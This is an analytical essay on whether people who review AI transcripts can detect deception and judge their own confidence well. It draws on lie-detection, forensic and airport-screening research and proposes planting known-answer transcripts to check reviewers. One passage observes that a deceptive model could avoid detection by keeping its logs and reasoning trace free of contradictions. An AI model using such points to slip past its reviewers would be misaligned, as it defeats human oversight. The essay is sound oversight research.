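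A model's apparent confidence may affect how much its deceptive answers influence readers. Asad and colleagues had models rate how firmly they could defend each answer. Answers with higher ratings tended to sound more confident to annotators (a correlation of 0.32). Other annotators saw pairs of deceptive answers to the same question, without the ratings, and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking. In 37 of 47 choices (79%), they picked the answer the model had rated as easier to defend.

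This suggests that some deceptive answers can be much more persuasive than others, but it doesn't establish that sounding confident persuades people, because the two answers in each pair came from different versions of a model and differed in content as well as tone. It also doesn't show that a confident tone stops reviewers from noticing deception. Annotators rated the answers they judged deceptive as sounding only slightly less confident than the others (7.4 compared with 7.9 on a 10-point scale).

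### Do the findings on human liars carry over?

The best reason to think findings about human deception apply to AI transcripts is that some of them depend on the judge's accuracy rather than on who the sender is. If reviewers can barely tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones, their confidence can't be very informative, whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

Some misplaced confidence probably also comes from the reader. Precise claims made the French students more confident when they judged news items, and language models can easily produce precise, fluent text about almost anything. People who are habitually confident probably remain so when the sender is a machine.

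The festival result fits this view, but it comes from a single chatbot in three invented cases. If AI models differ as much as human senders do in how honest they seem, then even with hundreds of players, a test of one model is weak evidence of how well they would judge another. A more capable model might have avoided the hedging and the deflecting questions, or it might have had less need to lie.

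The cues may not work on AI transcripts at all. Reality Monitoring, for instance, relies on signs of real memories, and neither festival chatbot had any real memories. Each had a few facts in its prompt and probably had to make up whatever else the player asked about. A detailed account from an AI model is therefore weak evidence that it is telling the truth, unless reviewers can check the details.

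The strongest objection to applying these findings to AI transcripts is that many of the transcripts can be checked. A reviewer who finds a log entry that contradicts the model's report can be both sure and right about what happened, unlike a judge who has only the statement. The 54% accuracy figure would be far too low for such transcripts.

That doesn't mean a reviewer's confidence can be trusted across a whole collection. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 transcripts, and 30 of them contain a clear contradiction, an openly stated plan to deceive, or a log that confirms what the model said. In the other 70, the reviewer has only the model's wording:

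| | Transcripts | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record or trace settles the matter | 30 | 95% | 95% |
| Wording only | 70 | 75% | 55% |
| All | 100 | 81% | 67% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Across all 100 transcripts, the reviewer looks moderately overconfident but seems to know which verdicts to trust, since the most confident ones are nearly always right. On the 70 transcripts without decisive evidence, the reviewer is 20 points overconfident, and the table gives no evidence that confidence is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. A carefully deceptive model would try to keep its transcripts in that group by not contradicting the log or writing its plan in the trace.

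## Do feedback, training or a machine's verdict improve accuracy or calibration?

A reviewer who is 75% sure but right 55% of the time could close the gap by becoming more accurate or less sure. Training in lie detection makes people slightly more accurate and clearly more suspicious. Feedback makes people's confidence more realistic in quizzes and visual tasks, but there is little evidence on whether it does so in lie detection. Advice from an accurate machine probably raises accuracy much more than training does, although people still do worse than the machine because they overrule it too often.

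### Training

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained judges with an untrained control group. Trained judges scored about a third of a standard deviation higher (g = 0.331). That is a gain of roughly four percentage points in a typical experiment, where chance alone gives judges' scores a standard deviation of about 12 points. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) also puts the gain at four or five points, about the difference between getting 11 and 12 answers right out of 20.

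Nearly all of the gain from training is on lies. In the 11 studies that allowed separate counts for lies and truths, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.422 standard deviations and accuracy on truths by only 0.060. When the training taught signs of honesty instead, only accuracy on truths improved, so people seem to find more of whatever they were trained to look for.

Levine argues that training affects cynicism more than ability. Some of the figures he cites allow a rough check (the last two columns follow from the first two):

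| | Lies caught | Truths recognized | Called deceptive | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judges | 49% | 58% | 45.5% | 0.18 |
| Trained judges | 55% | 56% | 49.5% | 0.28 |

The trained judges were more suspicious, but they were also slightly better at telling lies from truths. If training had only made them more suspicious, catching 55% of lies would have meant recognizing only about 52% of truths. The improvement is still too small to matter much when lies are rare. Among 1,000 transcripts of which 50 are deceptive, a trained team would catch about three more deceptive transcripts than an untrained team, but would also wrongly flag about 19 more honest ones.

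#### Verbal and nonverbal cues

Hauch and colleagues found that training had larger effects when it covered verbal content. Training in body language, tone of voice or a mixture of channels had only small effects. This is encouraging for transcript readers, who rely mostly on verbal content, and it fits the evidence that detail is a better cue than gaze.

Levine describes a field trial in which Ormerod and Dando (2014) gave airport security agents two weeks of training in one of two methods, then sent mock passengers through screening. Agents trained to look for suspicious behavior caught 3% of the mock passengers, while those trained to engage passengers actively and concentrate on what they said caught about two thirds. These rates don't show how many genuine passengers the agents also suspected. The trial supports training interviewers more than training readers, because someone reading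 a finished transcript can't ask questions.

#### Bogus training

Most training studies compare trained judges with people who had no training, so any improvement could come from the content of the training or merely from being told to examine the messages closely. In 2005, Levine and his colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a placebo group. One group learned four cues that earlier research had linked to deception, the placebo group learned four cues that research had found to be unrelated to it, and a control group got no training. The placebo group did best, and the group that learned the valid cues did worst.

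The researchers coded the messages to find out why. Three of the four "valid" cues pointed the wrong way in this material, so people who applied them correctly would have picked the wrong statements as lies. The messages came from only two senders, and a cue that works on average can easily fail with a particular person. On one cue, these two differed by 2.72 standard deviations, whereas no significant difference between lies and truths exceeded 0.35.

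A second experiment didn't reproduce the bogus group's lead. For the last one, the researchers taught cues that they already knew would separate lies from truths in the test messages:

| Training | Verdicts right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Bogus cues | 56% |
| Cues taken from the test messages | 58% |

So six of the eight points did not come from learning real cues. Both kinds of training also made judges much more likely to call a message a lie (d = 0.81), but suspicion alone can't raise accuracy above 50% when half of the messages are lies. Closer attention is a better explanation, and the researchers had suspected it beforehand. The bogus cues may also have happened to work for these two senders.

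The average gain of four or five points in training studies could therefore be mostly a placebo effect. The gain from verbal training may be more than that, but showing this would require a comparison with equally long training in useless verbal cues.

Levine's valid training worked only when the researchers had taken the cues from the same messages used in the test. Someone training reviewers for one AI model could try something similar by collecting transcripts of that model with known ground truth and teaching reviewers what distinguishes the deceptive ones. The statistical model in the festival experiment had learned from examples with known ground truth, which gave it an advantage over the players. But reviewers trained this way would still need to be tested on new transcripts.

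#### Confidence after training

Training that raises accuracy by four points makes people more overconfident if it raises their confidence by more than four. In Kassin and Fong's study, training increased overconfidence by making observers more confident but less accurate. However, those observers had mostly learned the kind of cues that Hauch and colleagues found least useful. Good training in verbal cues might affect confidence differently.

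### Feedback

People who judge deception outside the laboratory seldom find out whether they were right. Feedback might make them more accurate by teaching them which cues work, or it might only show them how often they are wrong and make them less confident.

There is good evidence that feedback reduces overconfidence in other tasks. In an experiment by Arkes and colleagues (1987), described by Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, people answered 35 general knowledge questions with two possible answers each. The first five were so hard that people did about as well as guessing, and half of the participants then found out which of those they had got right. On the remaining 30, these participants were less overconfident than the others.

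People can't have learned much general knowledge from five answers, but they could have learned that the quiz was harder than it felt. Haddara and Rahnev (2022) found the same kind of change when they gave feedback after every trial of visual tasks. Feedback improved calibration by changing how readily people gave one answer over another or a high confidence rating. It didn't make them better at the task or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

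In the terms used earlier, feedback improved calibration and left resolution alone, much as relabelling a judge's percentages would.

#### Feedback on lies

In *Genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration … or is it?* (Porter, McCabe and colleagues, 2007), 151 participants watched videos of 12 speakers and judged whether they were lying. Some participants received accurate feedback, some false feedback, and some none. The researchers also made some participants much more motivated to do well than others.

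Feedback had no overall effect on accuracy, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the three feedback groups were about equal in size, each gave only about 600 verdicts, and a gain of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected. Judging twelve speakers also leaves little time to learn. But Hauch and colleagues pooled many studies and found only a small effect for training based on feedback.

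Motivation had a much larger effect. Highly motivated judges were right 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the others, but they were more confident. They had fewer hits and more false alarms, so they were worse at telling lies from truths, not just more inclined towards one answer. An organization that tells its reviewers how much depends on catching every lie could make them less accurate and more confident.

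False feedback reduced this harm as effectively as accurate feedback did, so the benefit can't have come from learning which cues work. Porter and colleagues suggest that the motivated judges had tunnel vision, and that any comment on their verdicts prompted them to reconsider. They recommend that professionals regularly discuss their judgments with colleagues. That might well interrupt a hasty verdict, but colleagues who don't know which statements were true can't tell a judge how often his or her verdicts are wrong, and their agreement could make the judge more confident.

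Feedback may work better when it all concerns one sender, because a judge could then learn that sender's habits. People who review a single AI model would be in that position, at least until the developer replaced the model.

#### Fingerprints with known wrong answers

Forensic examiners, like investigators, can go without feedback on their errors. If they wrongly match a suspect's print to one from a crime scene, they may not find out for years. Some researchers have proposed the filler-control method, in which the examiner sees the suspect's print among several others known not to match. An examiner who picks one of these fillers has made an error and can be told so immediately.

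Rath and colleagues tested whether this reduces overconfidence. They showed 347 undergraduates a short training video and gave each eight sets of prints, four of which contained a match. One group compared the crime-scene print with a single suspect print and received no feedback. The other group compared it with four prints, the suspect's and three fillers, and learned of their mistake whenever they chose a filler. Everyone rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 105 forensic science students.

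Overconfidence in "match" verdicts rose sharply in both experiments. The table gives the researchers' overconfidence scores, along with the accuracy and average confidence that their results imply:

| | "Match" verdicts right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, one print | 65% | 66% | 1 point |
| Undergraduates, with fillers | 34% | 62% | 28 points |
| Forensic students, one print | 69% | 64% | −5 points |
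| Forensic students, with fillers | 42% | 70% | 28 points |

Fillers made the task much harder, because participants now had five possible answers instead of two. Their accuracy fell by about 30 points, while their confidence hardly reacted. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect: people adjust their confidence too little for the difficulty of a task, so they look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. (The accuracy figures are, if anything, generous, because the researchers left out cases where someone chose a filler although the suspect's print matched.)

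Because one group had both fillers and feedback and the other had neither, the experiment doesn't show that feedback is useless. Feedback may have reduced overconfidence, but by less than the fillers increased it. A third group with fillers but no feedback would have isolated the effect of feedback.

Rath and colleagues report that calibration didn't improve over the eight trials, even though participants chose a filler about half the time and so were corrected about four times each. However, they tested whether the link between confidence and accuracy grew stronger. Participants could have improved their calibration without strengthening that link by becoming less sure of every answer, as they did after feedback in the visual tasks. Participants also got no feedback after a correct answer, a wrong "no match", or a match to an innocent suspect.

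Fillers did protect innocent suspects, because many mistaken matches landed on fillers instead, where they were plainly mistakes. Undergraduates wrongly matched 13% of innocent suspects with fillers present and 36% without. When they matched the suspect with more than 90% confidence, they were right 93% of the time with fillers and 75% without. So although the method made participants more overconfident, it made their matches to the suspect more trustworthy. It also made "no match" weaker evidence of innocence.

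Rath and colleagues also describe a method that might give examiners feedback, though researchers have yet to test it. A go-between hands the examiner the real pair of prints and a mock pair with a known answer, and the examiner doesn't know which is which. The examiner judges each pair separately, so the mock pair doesn't make the real comparison harder.

### Advice from a machine

Software can detect lies in text better than most people can, so a judge might do better by consulting it, even without becoming more skilled at reading statements. The judge would still have to decide when to accept its verdict.

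In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte and colleagues had 373 participants each read ten written statements about an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Half of the statements were deceptive, with lies embedded in an account of a past experience. Participants saw an AI's rating of each statement on a scale from −50 (certainly deceptive) to 50 (certainly truthful), then gave their own rating on the same scale.

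The AI was fictitious. The researchers set its ratings to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told each group how accurate its AI was. They compared people with the AI by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen truth is rated more honest than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of the AI alone | AUC of people with its advice |
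|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The accurate AI helped people a great deal. The study had no group without advice, but the pooled d′ of 0.24 for unaided judges corresponds to an AUC of 0.57, the same as for participants with the inaccurate AI, which was barely better than chance. Participants with the accurate AI would still have done much better by copying its answers. The small difference between the inaccurate AI and the participants it advised could be due to chance.

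According to Loconte and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) used a machine learning model that was right 69% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule its verdicts or adjust them within limits.

Overruling an accurate machine tends to make people less accurate. Suppose a person who is right 55% of the time disagrees with a machine that is right 89% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The machine will be right in 87% of their disagreements. If the machine is right only 54% of the time, the two are about equally likely to be right when they disagree.

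#### Why people depart from the machine

Participants departed from the AI's ratings mainly when it classified a statement as deceptive. On average, they rated those statements 19 points more honest than the AI did, and rated statements it had classified as truthful 5 points less honest. The higher the AI's confidence, the more their ratings differed from its own, especially for statements it had classified as deceptive. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people's default assumption that others are honest and the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

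However, mild truth bias and a habit of averaging their own impression with the AI's rating could produce most of this pattern, even if people aren't reacting against the AI's confidence. Suppose a participant's own impression of every statement is 14 points on the honest side, and the participant always settles halfway between that and the AI's rating. An AI rating of −5 would lead to an answer of 4.5, a departure of about 10 points. A rating of −45 would lead to −15.5, a departure of about 30. Averaged over all levels of confidence, the departures would be about 20 points for accusations and 5 or 6 for "truthful" verdicts, close to what the researchers found. To show an aversion to confident accusations, researchers would have to find that people give the AI's rating less weight as its confidence rises.

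The researchers also assigned the AI's confidence at random in this experiment, so its very confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than its less confident ones. Participants lost accuracy when they departed from an accurate AI's verdicts, but they would have gained none by trusting its confident verdicts more than the others. A real system with well-calibrated confidence would show people which verdicts were more likely to be right, and they might learn to use that information.

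Some participants departed from the AI's ratings because they thought their own judgment was better. Afterwards, participants compared their performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (favoring the AI) to 10 (favoring themselves). They averaged 6.5 with the inaccurate AI and 6.0 with the accurate one, both above the midpoint of 5.5. Even people advised by an AI that was right 89% of the time thought, on average, that they had done slightly better than it had. Those who rated themselves higher also tended to depart further from the AI's ratings (a correlation of 0.34).

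#### When doubting an accusation is sensible

The reluctance to accept accusations was a mistake in this experiment because half of the statements were deceptive. If one in twenty were deceptive, and the machine were right about 89% of both lies and truths, only 30% of its accusations would be right, so a reviewer who declined to call those senders liars would usually be correct. An accusation would still raise the chance of deception from 5% to 30%, which is a good reason to look for other evidence.

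An algorithm's advice can also change who gets accused of lying. Von Schenk and colleagues (2024) gave some people no algorithm, showed others its predictions every time, and let a third group choose whether to see them. People were less willing to accuse anyone without the algorithm's support. Those who chose to see a prediction were more likely to follow the algorithm when it predicted a lie than those who saw predictions automatically. However, people who ask for a prediction may already be suspicious, so choosing to see it may not have caused the difference.

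#### When the machine is wrong

Advice is useful only if people can ignore it when it is bad. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, studied this with faces instead of statements. Their 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. They received advice, half of it wrong, that supposedly came from an AI or from people.

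Participants were right 66% of the time, about the same as the 67% in an earlier study where people judged such faces without advice. Whether the advice supposedly came from an AI made no significant difference. People who said they had always used the advice were about eight points less accurate than people who said they hadn't used it.

The advice seems to have changed participants' minds about equally often when it was right and when it was wrong. They agreed with 30 of the 40 correct pieces of advice and 17 of the 40 wrong ones. People who ignored the advice and were right 67% of the time would have agreed with about 27 correct pieces and 13 wrong ones. Compared with that, the advice corrected three or four answers and spoiled about four. Pearson and colleagues conclude instead that people used the advice strategically, relying on it more when it was right.

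That is worrying for lie detection. People judging the faces were right two times in three without help, but they are worse at detecting lies, so they are less able to notice a bad verdict.

#### Confidence with a machine's advice

None of these results shows whether advice improves calibration. AUC depends only on the order of people's ratings, and the participants in Loconte and colleagues' experiment rated their own performance only once, at the end.

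A machine's verdict could plausibly improve or worsen calibration. Agreement from an accurate machine should make people more confident, with good reason, but agreement from an inaccurate one might make them just as confident. The advisers in these experiments gave only a verdict or a score. A language model could also argue for its verdict, and a well-written argument for a wrong verdict could do more harm than a wrong score.

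### Which of these change calibration?

| | Accuracy | Readiness to accuse | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in cues | Slightly better | Higher | Unknown, but confidence can rise |
| Bogus training | Better in some experiments | Higher | Unknown |
| Feedback on lies | No clear change | Unclear | Unknown |
| Feedback on quizzes and visual tasks | Little or no change | Doesn't apply | Better |
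| Filler fingerprints with error feedback | Worse overall, better for matches to the suspect | Lower against suspects | Worse |
| Advice from an accurate machine | Probably much better | Higher than without advice in one experiment | Unknown |

Feedback is the most promising way to improve reviewers' calibration in lie detection, although the evidence for it comes from other tasks. It would have to cover correct verdicts as well as mistakes, and it shouldn't make the judgments harder. It would probably leave resolution as low as before. A machine detector might improve resolution if its confidence scores are informative, because reviewers could then be surer of the verdicts with higher scores. Researchers could test both at once by showing reviewers a real detector's confidence scores and telling them after each verdict whether they and the detector were right.

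## How would one check the calibration of people who review AI transcripts?

An organization could check its reviewers' calibration by slipping transcripts with known answers into their ordinary work, asking how confident they are in each verdict, and comparing their confidence with how often they are right. A hundred verdicts are enough to reveal serious overconfidence, but it can take many hundreds to tell whether a reviewer is right more often when more confident.

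The design below is inferred from lie-detection research, airport security and other fields, because there seems to be no published trial with reviewers of AI transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies have begun testing their automated monitors with planted failures, but that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who read what the monitors flag. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the nearest result, from a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the problem. Those defects weren't necessarily deceptive, though.

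### The check, step by step

1. Collect transcripts with established ground truth, both deceptive and honest, labeled from evidence that reviewers can't see.
2. Mix these known-answer items, unmarked, among ordinary transcripts. Give each reviewer a different random selection, much as Bogaard and colleagues drew each judge's eight statements from a pool of 28.
3. Ask for a verdict and the chance that it is right, from 50% to 100%, before any discussion or machine advice.
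4. If reviewers normally see a machine's verdict, show it now and ask for both answers again.
5. Score the known-answer items, with separate results for "deceptive" and "honest" verdicts.
6. After a batch, show reviewers how often they were right at each level of confidence.
7. Test them again on new items.

The honest items matter as much as the deceptive ones. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that without honest items, a reviewer who rejected everything would seem to have perfect detection. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted sabotage attempts that an organization catches, and rates the feasibility of this as "low to moderate". Either test would also need honest items and confidence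 ratings to check calibration.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also recommends recording the reviewer's judgment before revealing the machine's. Comparing the reviewer's judgments from before and after can show whether the advice did harm. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people rated their confidence before and after AI systems argued about a claim. Their average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The final scores alone would have shown that debate was better than consultancy, but not that consultancy made people's scores worse.

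The two sets of answers can also show whether reviewers use the machine well. Gan and Gan give a rule for combining a person and a machine that rely on independent evidence:

combined d′² = person's d′² + machine's d′²

Adding a reviewer with a d′ of 0.24, which is typical of lie detection, to a detector with a d′ of 1 could raise the combined d′ to about 1.03 and accuracy from the detector's 69% to 70%. If reviewers with access to that detector scored well below 69%, they would probably be overruling it too often.

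The Brier score suits this check because reviewers get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A reviewer who thinks a verdict has a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 if they report 60%, and 0.33 if they report 90%.

Feedback improved calibration in quizzes and visual tasks, but it might not in transcript review. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites a study that, according to its title, found that feedback based on a scoring rule did not improve calibration. The retest is therefore essential, and some reviewers should take it without having had feedback. Without that comparison, an organization that retrained only its worst scorers would probably see them improve even if the feedback did nothing, because some of them had been unlucky the first time.

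### How many verdicts does it take?

The imaginary judge from the section on measurement gave 100 verdicts, was right 56% of the time and was 75% confident on average. The standard error of that accuracy is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100), or about five percentage points. The 19-point gap between confidence and accuracy is almost four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Other questions need more data. The figures for detecting a difference are based on an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level.

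| Aim | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| Detect overconfidence of 19 points | About 55 |
| Estimate accuracy at one confidence level to within 10 points | About 96 at that level |
| Tell 55% accuracy from 65% between two confidence levels | About 370 at each level |
| Tell 53% accuracy from 60%, as for the imaginary judge | About 780 at each level |

Detecting overconfidence takes relatively few verdicts because every verdict contributes to one average, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is often large. Measuring resolution, or how much more accurate reviewers are when they feel sure, takes more verdicts because it requires comparing two accuracies that are probably close together. If a reviewer were right 80% of the time when sure and 60% when unsure, about 80 verdicts at each level would be enough to detect the difference.

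Testing whether a reviewer can tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones also takes many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without would give d′ a standard error of about 0.25 for reviewers who catch half the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the clean cases. For a reviewer with a d′ of 0.24 and no preference for either answer, the standard error would be about 0.18, so even 200 verdicts probably wouldn't show that this reviewer was doing better than guessing.

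Sampling error also affects a retest. With 100 verdicts before feedback and 100 after, the measured change in overconfidence has a standard error of about seven points, so an improvement of less than about 14 points could be due to chance.

These numbers are large compared with how many transcripts people currently review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts a week out of roughly 100,000 that the company's monitors flag. If the company added five known-answer items a week and one person read each, it would take 11 weeks to collect enough verdicts to detect a 19-point gap for the team as a whole, and almost three years to tell 55% accuracy from 65%.

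### Many verdicts on few transcripts

Having ten people read each known-answer transcript would produce verdicts ten times as fast, but those verdicts would all depend on the same few transcripts, which might be unusually easy or misleading.

Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, studied this with 19,348 verdicts from 50 people who had judged one another's true and false answers. They simulated smaller experiments by repeatedly drawing some of the judges and senders at random, and measured how much average accuracy varied from one draw to the next. These are the results for experiments with 500 verdicts:

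| Senders | Judges | Standard deviation of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 6.2 points |
| 5 | 100 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 25 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 3.2 points |

They call fewer than 200 verdicts "clearly problematic" and advise collecting at least 500. They also recommend at least 20 senders and 50 judges to keep results within ten points of the usual average. This advice is for measuring average accuracy. Judging by the table above, 500 verdicts could still be too few to measure resolution.

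It is unclear what "20 senders" should mean for a team that reviews one AI model. *Disentangling Person and Message Effects on Variation in Lie-Detection Judgments* analyzed more than 45,000 verdicts on several messages from each sender. Messages differed in how easy they were to judge, but senders did not. Most of the variation between messages came from whether they were true or false. This casts doubt on the earlier conclusion that some people are much better liars than others. It also suggests that many varied transcripts from one model might be enough to measure how well reviewers judge it, though another model could be harder to judge.

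Repeated verdicts on the same transcript give less information about readers' accuracy than verdicts on different transcripts. Suppose readers are right 55% of the time on average, but their chance of being right varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. By a rough calculation, 500 verdicts spread over ten transcripts are then only as informative as about 90 verdicts on 90 different transcripts. Spread over 100 transcripts, they are as informative as about 370 verdicts on different transcripts.

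Confidence ratings can also be misleading when they come from only a few transcripts. If a set of ten includes one honest transcript that looks deceptive to nearly everyone, the whole team could seem far too confident in its accusations, and another ten transcripts might give a very different impression.

### Known-answer items in airport security

Airports have used known-answer items for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether it was a projection. Pistillo and colleagues note that American clinical laboratories must likewise process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

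In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1,199,838 projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to project a threat image into 2.9% of bags. To find out how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, they measured the reliability of screeners' scores, which is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance.

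It took 93 to 189 projections per screener, depending on the half-year, to reach a reliability of 0.7, which the researchers consider enough for a first indication. Reaching 0.9 took 357 to 728. The number required rose over time because the average detection rate climbed to around 90%, leaving less room for screeners to differ.

Transcript reviewers would probably need to judge far more items, because people differ so little in how well they detect lies. In the data that Levine, Daiku and Masip used, judges' accuracy had a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and chance alone would have produced about two and a half. If reviewers' true accuracy had a standard deviation of two points, measuring it with a reliability of 0.7 would take about 1,400 verdicts per reviewer. A check of this kind is therefore a poor way to rank reviewers by accuracy. Ranking them by overconfidence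 is more realistic, since people seem to differ more in their usual confidence than in their accuracy.

Buser and colleagues also compared screeners' performance on projections with their performance on nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projections had almost 50% higher odds of catching the auditor's item. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projections. Scores on known-answer items could therefore identify better screeners while overstating how well all of them would do against a real threat.

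These results are good evidence that planted items can measure detection during ordinary work. They don't show that such items can measure calibration, because the system recorded whether screeners caught each threat but not how sure they were. The researchers also had no usable data on false alarms.

### How the check could mislead

#### Easier items

Transcripts whose labels are certain are often easy to judge, because the log or reasoning trace that convinced the researcher can also convince the reviewer. People tend to be more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), so reviewers could look well calibrated on the test and still be badly overconfident on real transcripts. Scoring transcripts with decisive evidence separately from those without it would reduce the problem.

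An AI adviser can also be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, and that, like people, they became more overconfident as questions got harder.

#### More frequent deception

If half the known-answer items are deceptive but only one in twenty real transcripts is, a reviewer could be well calibrated on the test and far too sure of accusations at work. One can correct for this with odds:

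corrected odds of deception = stated odds × (real odds / test odds)

Suppose that when reviewers say they are 75% sure a transcript is deceptive, they are right 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1, on a test where half the transcripts are deceptive. If 1 in 20 transcripts is deceptive in real work, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are then 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%.

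The correction assumes that reviewers read the same way no matter how rare deception is. Buser and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to miss rare targets, so a test full of deceptive transcripts could also exaggerate the share a reviewer would normally catch. Planting fewer deceptive transcripts is more realistic but slower. To judge 100 of them at the airport's rate of 2.9%, reviewers would need to read about 3,400 transcripts.

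#### Items that reviewers recognize

Reviewers may recognize planted transcripts by an invented company name, an odd date or unusual formatting. Airport screeners have reported spotting projected threats because they looked artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners on a sample of 600 images. In about one in six, the threat was poorly aligned with the objects around it. Screeners found these threats more easily, but the effect on the overall results was small. Without the poorly aligned images, the airport's screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

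The organization could check whether planted transcripts are recognizable by asking reviewers afterwards which ones they thought were planted. If reviewers guess better than chance, the planted transcripts need to be harder to tell from real ones. Even if reviewers can't recognize them, knowing that tests are going on may make reviewers read everything more carefully than they otherwise would. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate detection for this reason.

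Reusing items is also risky. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners' scores rose because they had become more skilled or because they had seen the same threats before. They also warn that a screener who is told a bag contains no projected threat may assume the bag is safe. Transcript reviewers could make the same mistake if they got feedback immediately, so feedback here comes after a whole batch.

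#### Wrong labels

Wrong labels lower measured accuracy most for the verdicts that are most often right. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's mistakes. Verdicts that are right 90% of the time will match the labels only 82% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated reviewer will look eight points overconfident on them. Verdicts that are right 55% of the time will match the labels 54% of the time. The gap between the two kinds of verdict shrinks from 35 points to 28, which makes confidence look less informative than it is.

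Labels based on other readers' opinions can cause the opposite error if the reviewer shares their mistakes. Gan and Gan recommend using independently adjudicated cases. They also point out that planted errors measure only how well people detect that kind of error. A reviewer who reliably notices false claims about test results may overlook a misleading summary in which every sentence is true.

#### A new model

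An organization might find that a reviewer's "75%" verdicts are right 65% of the time on one model's transcripts, and the developer might then release a model that deceives more subtly. If those verdicts were right only 52% of the time on the new model's transcripts, detecting the change would take about 220 verdicts at that confidence level for each model. The developer may have released another model by then. Any correction should therefore be provisional for a new model, and the organization should start a new check as soon as it has suitable transcripts.

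### Using the scores

The simplest use of a calibration check is to adjust the percentages reviewers state. With only 100 verdicts, one correction for all confidence levels is safer than a separate one for each. The imaginary judge's average confidence was 25 points above 50% and accuracy was six points above it, so one could keep about a quarter of each rating's distance from 50%. A stated 60% becomes 52.5%, 75% becomes about 56% and 90% becomes 60%, close to the judge's actual results of 53%, 55% and 60%. This correction still needs testing on new items, and accusations also need the correction for how rare deception is.

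Sending uncertain cases to a second reader works only if the reviewer is wrong more often when less confident. The imaginary judge gave 30 verdicts with 60% confidence, and 14 of them were wrong. A random 30 would have contained about 13 mistakes, so choosing the least confident verdicts found only about one more. By contrast, if a judge's impressions had a d′ of 1 and confidence perfectly followed their strength, the less confident half of the verdicts would contain about two thirds of the mistakes.

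A second reader can still improve accuracy. *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals* reports that result from a test of 250 participants on written statements. But averaging the impressions of two typical readers would raise accuracy only from about 55% to 57%, even if their errors were unrelated. The second reader would be more useful with different evidence, such as the full log, and should give a verdict before seeing the first reader's.

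The scores could also help show whether human oversight works. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which might include whether overseers have had adequate training, with studies of whether overseers detect faulty outputs. Testing reviewers on items with known answers would be such a study. Pooled results for a team are better suited to this than individual scores, which may be too unreliable to justify penalties. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person tested.

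When a reviewer accuses a model of deception, the scores mainly show how much outside evidence the reviewer needs. In the example above, a verdict of "75% sure it's deceptive" was right only 14% of the time when one transcript in twenty was deceptive. Raising that to 90% would take independent evidence 57 times as likely if the model was deceiving as if it was honest. A log showing that the model read a failed test result just before reporting success might be that strong, but another reader's suspicion of the same wording would not be.
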